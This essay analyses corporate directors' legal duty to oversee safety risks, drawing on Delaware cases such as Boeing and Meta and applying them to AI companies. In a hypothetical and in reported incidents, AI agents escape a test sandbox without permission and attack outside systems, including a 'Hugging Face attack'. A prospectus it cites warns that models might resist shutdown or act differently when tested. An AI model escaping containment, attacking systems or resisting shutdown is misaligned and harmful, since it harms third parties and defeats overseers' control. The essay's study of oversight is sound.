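The duty is best known from a case about Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them of serious problems. He also called the claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Courts still repeat the phrase, as the law firm Jones Day notes in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

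Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's idea. It said directors fail if they neglect to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they have one and consciously ignore what they learn from it. AmSouth, the bank in the case, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff did not report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because the bank had a compliance programme and nobody had warned the board that the programme was failing.

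Under either route, shareholders have to prove bad faith, which means showing that directors "were conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs", as quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2019). A director who reads a safety report carelessly and misses the point has not acted in bad faith. Most Delaware companies also excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, as the law allows, but they cannot excuse bad faith.

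The company suffered the loss, so the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. Before shareholders can take over the claim and question witnesses, they must also give specific facts showing that at least half of the directors could not judge it fairly, usually because those directors might have to pay.

Shareholders who sue must also make the case against each director separately. In June 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed claims over a biotech company's abandoned stock market listing, partly because the shareholder had not given facts about each director that suggested bad faith. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026), the judge stressed that courts presume directors act in good faith, and that disagreeing with a board's decision does not rebut that presumption.

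### Ice cream and aircraft

The Delaware Supreme Court made the duty more demanding in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream spread listeria in 2015. Three customers died, and the company recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

Blue Bell made nothing but ice cream, so the court treated food safety as "mission critical". The company's managers had reported to the board on operations in general and decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. The court wrote that the oversight duty "would be a chimera" if such reporting were enough, as quoted by JD Supra. According to Mondaq, the shareholders alleged that the company had found increasingly serious problems before the outbreak, but no record showed the board discussing them.

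Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had followed government rules and been inspected regularly. The court held that this did not show the directors themselves were monitoring safety. By the same reasoning, an AI company's directors could not rely only on having METR's evaluators on site. They would need a way to receive METR's findings and would need to discuss them regularly.

The Delaware judge Morgan Zurn let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, found that the shareholders had adequately alleged two kinds of failure: the directors had no system for hearing about aircraft safety, and they ignored the warning of the first crash.

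According to the allegations about the missing system, none of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, but it never mentioned "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX from the plane's development until regulators grounded it in 2019. A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. The law firm Kramer Levin found it striking that, in Zurn's view, the allegations directly met the requirement that directors knew they were failing. Judges normally have to infer that knowledge from circumstances.

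Zurn had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, and no trial tested them. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid Boeing, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. The shareholders' lawyers could take up to $29.7 million of the settlement, according to Carrier Management, which would leave the company about $208 million.

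In the settlement, Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to have at least three directors who knew aviation. Its bylaws would require the chair and chief executive to be different people. An ombudsperson would take safety concerns from employees for at least five years. The ombudsperson reports to the company's chief aerospace safety officer, according to Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, so these concerns still reach a manager first.

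These are sensible reforms, and few other lawsuits have done as much to put technical knowledge on a board. But the better-qualified board had not fixed the factory's problems by January 2024, when a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it.

### The suit against Meta's directors

Meta's shareholders got further than Boeing's. In 2012 Meta, then called Facebook, settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and agreed to get users' permission before sharing their data. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica later obtained data on millions of users. The FTC found that Meta had violated the agreement and fined it $5 billion in 2019.

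The shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg, Marc Andreessen and other directors of failing to stop repeated privacy violations. They also claimed that the board had agreed to the $5 billion settlement to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The case was the first of its kind to reach trial, on 16 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to testify.

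The $190 million settlement sum stayed secret until 20 November 2025, when Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025) reported it from court filings. The court had approved the settlement by April 2026. The shareholders had originally sought at least $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), so they recovered less than 3% of what they sought.

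Meta's directors settled investors' privacy claims for $190 million, which their insurers paid to Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025). Zuckerberg owns 14% of the company, so about $27 million of that benefited him, before legal fees. Facebook's users received nothing. The settlement also required Meta to strengthen board oversight of privacy and protections for whistleblowers, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*.

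Insurance reduces the financial threat to directors but doesn't remove it. Policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a final court judgment has established it. Directors therefore have a strong reason to settle before judgment, and the public seldom learns whether they broke the law.

The Meta case was also stronger than most future cases against AI companies will be, because Facebook had broken a specific legal agreement. Directors can't knowingly let a company break the law, even if doing so is profitable, but they have much more freedom to take ordinary business risks. In 2009, for example, a Delaware judge dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors, who had missed warnings about the mortgage market before the financial crisis.

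### What shareholders can find out before suing

Shareholders need specific facts to start a case, and many get them by asking for the company's records. Delaware lets shareholders inspect these records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Judges used to allow requests for emails when formal records were not enough.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders can now generally see board and committee minutes, the papers directors received, recent financial statements, and a few other formal documents, but normally not emails or text messages. If a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to hand over the nearest equivalent. A judge can also order it to hand over other records, but only if the shareholder shows a compelling need with strong evidence.

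Suppose an AI company's head of security emails one director about an unsafe test, and the director deletes the message and tells nobody. Before 2025, a persistent shareholder might have obtained the email from the company's server. Now the shareholder would probably see only minutes that don't mention the test. Such minutes can support a claim that the board had no system for overseeing safety, but they can't show that a director ignored a warning.

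The same law made it harder to challenge directors' independence. If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, judges must presume that the director has no disqualifying interest, and shareholders need "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut that presumption. Hunton's *Delaware Sees First Court Challenge Under Enhanced Director Safeguards* describes the first case under this rule, in which the court dismissed a challenge to a $50 million share award for a company's founder. Serving on other boards with him did not disqualify the directors, but claims about their own pay largely went ahead.

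The stock exchange test for director independence does not depend on who gave a director the seat, so directors chosen by the controlling founder of a Delaware company can now get extra protection in court.

Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, went further with a 2025 law that lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of shares, for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX was worth about $1.75 trillion at its listing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). At that valuation, a 3% stake would be worth more than $50 billion.

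### Two written warnings at an invented AI company

A hypothetical Delaware AI company has seven directors. On 3 March its head of security writes to the board that agents in a hacking test have reached the internet without permission. On 14 April she writes that it has happened twice more, and recommends stopping the tests until an outside firm has checked the sandbox. The tests continue. On 9 June the agents break into a payments company, and the AI company eventually pays $600 million in compensation and fines. Its shareholders sue the directors to recover the money.

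Six facts would decide most of the case.

| Fact | Better for the shareholders | Better for the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Who read the warnings | At least four directors read both | Only the chief executive did |
| What the board did in response | Nothing | Asked for a repair and received a plausible report that it had worked |
| What the minutes contain | No mention of the tests | A discussion, questions and a deadline |
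| What the warnings were about | A breach of law | A risk that no law covered |
| How central the risk was | The company had told investors it could be catastrophic | It affected a minor product |
| Who is on the board when shareholders sue | The same seven people | Four of the seven have left |

How the directors respond to a warning matters most. Suppose they discussed the April letter for twenty minutes, the chief technology officer assured them that a new filter had solved the problem, and the filter failed in June. A cautious board would have stopped the tests, but these directors would probably win a lawsuit because they tried to deal with the warning. If the chair had instead told the head of security to stop putting such warnings in writing because a product launch was close, a judge could easily find bad faith.

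The case is harder if the directors received both letters and the minutes mention neither. The directors might say they discussed the letters by phone, but the court in the Boeing case was unsympathetic to this kind of defense. It thought it "reasonable to infer" that evidence in the directors' favor did not exist if the company had not produced it (quoted in a 2021 alert by the law firm Weil Gotshal). The shareholders' claim would probably survive, and the directors would then have good reason to settle.

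If the chief executive was the only director who had read the letters, the other directors could not have ignored them. The shareholders would have to argue instead that the board had no proper system for hearing about safety, which would be plausible if the chief executive could decide what the board saw, as at Blue Bell. Replacing directors also helps the defence, because the court looks at the board in office when the shareholders sue. Four new directors who face no liability could fairly decide whether the company should sue the other three.

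California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company promised in its framework to contain agents during tests, the head of security was warning of a possible legal violation and not just a business risk. Safety laws like this can therefore expose directors to lawsuits even when the company's fines are small.

A successful oversight suit against the directors would do little for the payments company. The directors owe it no oversight duty, so it would have to sue the AI company under ordinary law. Zurn acknowledged at the start of her opinion that the primary victims of the Boeing crashes were the dead and their families, but the case before her was about Boeing's losses.

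### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

An ordinary company's directors do not have to consider losses elsewhere in the economy, even if their own shareholders bear them. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued in a lawsuit that most investors own shares in many companies, so Meta's directors should consider the damage its products might do to those other companies. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in April 2024, ruling that directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in that company, according to Mondaq's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*. A pension fund that wants Meta to be more careful for the sake of its other holdings therefore has to persuade the directors or outvote Zuckerberg.

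The directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI Group, must consider people other than shareholders, but only shareholders can sue directors who fail to do so. Under Delaware law, the shareholders who sue must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

The listing therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, 2% of the shares would be worth $30 billion. Now $2 million in shares is enough, less than a twentieth of what the average employee was estimated to hold. An engineer who thought the directors had neglected the public purpose could sue them without persuading any large investor to join. OpenAI Group is still private, so its employees would together need to hold 2% of the shares to sue, while Microsoft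 and the OpenAI Foundation each hold far more.

Winning a lawsuit is harder, because a decision about balancing interests satisfies the law if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict. Faced with the earlier release that would earn $2 billion and cause $5 billion of expected damage to other people, Anthropic's directors could read both figures, conclude that the revenue would pay for essential safety research, and probably satisfy the law.

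Directors who failed this test would rarely have to pay damages. If they have no conflict of interest, the law does not treat a failure to balance competing interests as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's founding document says otherwise, so the usual protection from damages applies. A shareholder who won in court might get an order making the directors reconsider.

Judges would also struggle to measure success. In its prospectus, Anthropic mentions its "Company Purpose" 42 times, by the Los Angeles Times' count, and warns that it cannot assure investors of achieving it. The experts quoted by La Nación thought the company had wide leeway in choosing how to measure its benefit to society. Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, and their experience is little guide to how a company whose purpose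 concerns all of humanity will fare.

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so attorneys general enforce its directors' duties. Attorneys general don't need to own a minimum stake or show that anyone lost money. They can demand records and ask a court to remove directors or recover misused assets. They can therefore act on a danger before it causes a loss, which shareholders suing over directors' duty of oversight can seldom do.

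Members of the public usually can't bring such a case, so they depend on the attorney general having the interest and staff to do so. Shareholders could challenge the nine people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards over a decision they made at the Group, and an attorney general could challenge them over how they supervised it at the Foundation. In theory, they are under closer legal supervision than the directors of any other large AI company.

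### Official inquiries, employees and investors

Directors also respond to pressure outside lawsuits. A change that follows pressure from a senator or a petition was not necessarily caused by it, so the table separates changes that someone required from changes that only came afterward.

| Pressure | What changed on the board | Link |
|---|---|---|
| FTC case against Facebook, 2019 | A new committee of independent directors for privacy | Shown: the settlement required it |
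| Boeing shareholders' suit | More directors with aviation experience, and a separate chair | Shown: the settlement required it |
| Attorneys general's terms for OpenAI, 2025 | Two Foundation directors without a seat at the Group | Shown: the terms required it |
| Senators' letters to OpenAI, September 2026 | Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board that month | Plausible at most |
| Petition by OpenAI employees, 2026 | No announced change | None shown |
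| Anthropic's disclosures to investors, 2026 | A safety and risk committee | Plausible |

An official inquiry can lead to changes in a company's board, as the FTC's did at Facebook. The settlement set out how the company should choose the members of its privacy committee and made it harder for Zuckerberg to remove them. The agency could insist on this because it had found a violation and Facebook wanted to end the case.

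On 9 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In a six-page letter to Sam Altman, he called it reckless to continue the tests after signs of rogue behavior, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). He asked 16 questions and wanted answers and documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

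Hawley had found a real gap, because METR's investigators did not determine when OpenAI had learned of the agents' behavior and could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. But he sent his letter to the chief executive. Directors would have had to account for themselves if he had also written to Zico Kolter and asked when the Safety and Security Committee first heard about the problem.

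Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied to both senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. Christiano was appointed the same month the senators raised their questions, and the attorneys general's existing requirement for a second separate director by late October explains that timing better than the senators' pressure does. Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate in January.

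Boston 25 News thought the senators were also reacting to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that week. If so, senators saw his posts within two days, which is less time than most internal reports take to reach a board.

The petition that 394 OpenAI employees had signed by October is harder to connect with any board decision. OpenAI paused some training in September but cited security incidents as the reason.

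OpenAI's directors gave way to employees in 2023 after nearly the whole staff signed a letter threatening to leave within days. People who sign a petition about the pace of AI development are only asking directors to consider an opinion, which the directors can do without changing anything.

Pressure without legal force can work very slowly, as investors' efforts at Meta show. Shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, but the company resisted and Zuckerberg could outvote them. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, so the shareholders had been right about the cost.

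### What directors sign when a company lists

Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their main risks. An early version of Anthropic's prospectus spent about 80 of its 261 pages on risks and 48 on the business itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. SpaceX had spent about 38 of 277 pages on risks. Anthropic warned that its models might "resist shutdown" and that it is less able to assess a model's safety when the model notices it is being tested. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety.

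Risk disclosures mainly protect the company. Investors who were warned that a model might cause a catastrophe will find it hard to claim later that Anthropic hid the danger. The company also warned that shareholders might struggle to replace its directors (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*), but the warning does not make replacing them any easier.

Disclosure law puts legal pressure on directors that the oversight duty does not. Under federal law, a majority of the board must sign the registration statement, and directors can be personally liable for a serious misstatement in it, even if investors don't prove bad faith. Outside directors can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed the document was accurate, so they have a good reason to ask managers what the safety tests found.

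Directors also have to be careful not to describe a harm as merely possible when it has already happened. Facebook's investors sued because the company had said its data could be misused when Cambridge Analytica had already misused it, and a federal appeals court let that part of the case proceed in 2023. Anthropic's models had broken into real systems before the company filed, so a warning that treated such a break-in as purely hypothetical would have been risky for everyone who signed it.

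The disclosures may also help shareholders who sue directors over poor oversight. After telling investors that its product could pose existential risks, a company can hardly claim that safety is a side issue its directors could leave to managers. This may be one reason Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Stock exchange rules require an audit committee but not a safety committee, and Anthropic could equally have created one out of its own concern about safety or to reassure investors.

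Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, expects Anthropic's listing to make the company more open because investors will keep asking questions. He thinks this incentive could be as powerful as the company's formal structure. The listing should produce more information about risks that affect the share price. Investors have shown less interest in other risks, judging by the votes on AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta.

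### Whether fear of liability makes directors look away

Lawyers who advise boards tend to think liability makes directors more careful. After the Boeing decision, Weil Gotshal told directors to oversee the safety risks most important to their company and to keep records of that oversight that they could later show to shareholders. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason many large companies have made a particular board committee responsible for overseeing AI, though investors and customers were also asking about AI.

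A written warning may expose a director to liability. AmSouth's directors won their case because nobody had told them that the bank's controls were failing. They might have lost if they had received a written warning and done nothing. A director who thinks only about liability would therefore want a safety committee, regular meetings and neat minutes, but as few specific warnings as possible. Managers who understand this can give bad news orally or send it through lawyers so that it stays privileged.

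Later cases made it riskier for boards to avoid written warnings. The directors of Blue Bell and Boeing got into trouble because their records contained so little about safety. A board that avoids every written warning can end up with the same empty minutes, and a judge may assume that it did nothing about safety. Directors are safest when they have a written warning and a written response to it, which is also best for everyone else.

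The main danger is a board that receives many safety reports, none specific enough to require a decision. Its minutes would show a safety briefing at every meeting, which answers the complaint against Boeing's board, and no director would have consciously ignored anything. Delaware's 2025 changes make this approach more attractive to boards, because shareholders now see mostly the formal papers that managers and lawyers prepare. They usually won't see a frank email about a failed safeguard unless a lawsuit survives its first stage.

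Liability therefore probably improves how boards oversee safety more than it changes what they decide. It gives directors a strong reason to meet about safety but a weaker one to halt a model, because courts usually don't hold them liable for a sincere but mistaken decision to go ahead.

The law could make warnings harder for directors to avoid by requiring someone to send them. California's SB 53 already does this for concerns raised through its anonymous channel. A director who receives one of these reports can't later claim not to have known about the problem. METR's right to publish its findings has a similar effect at Anthropic, because a director would struggle to explain how they had missed a public warning.
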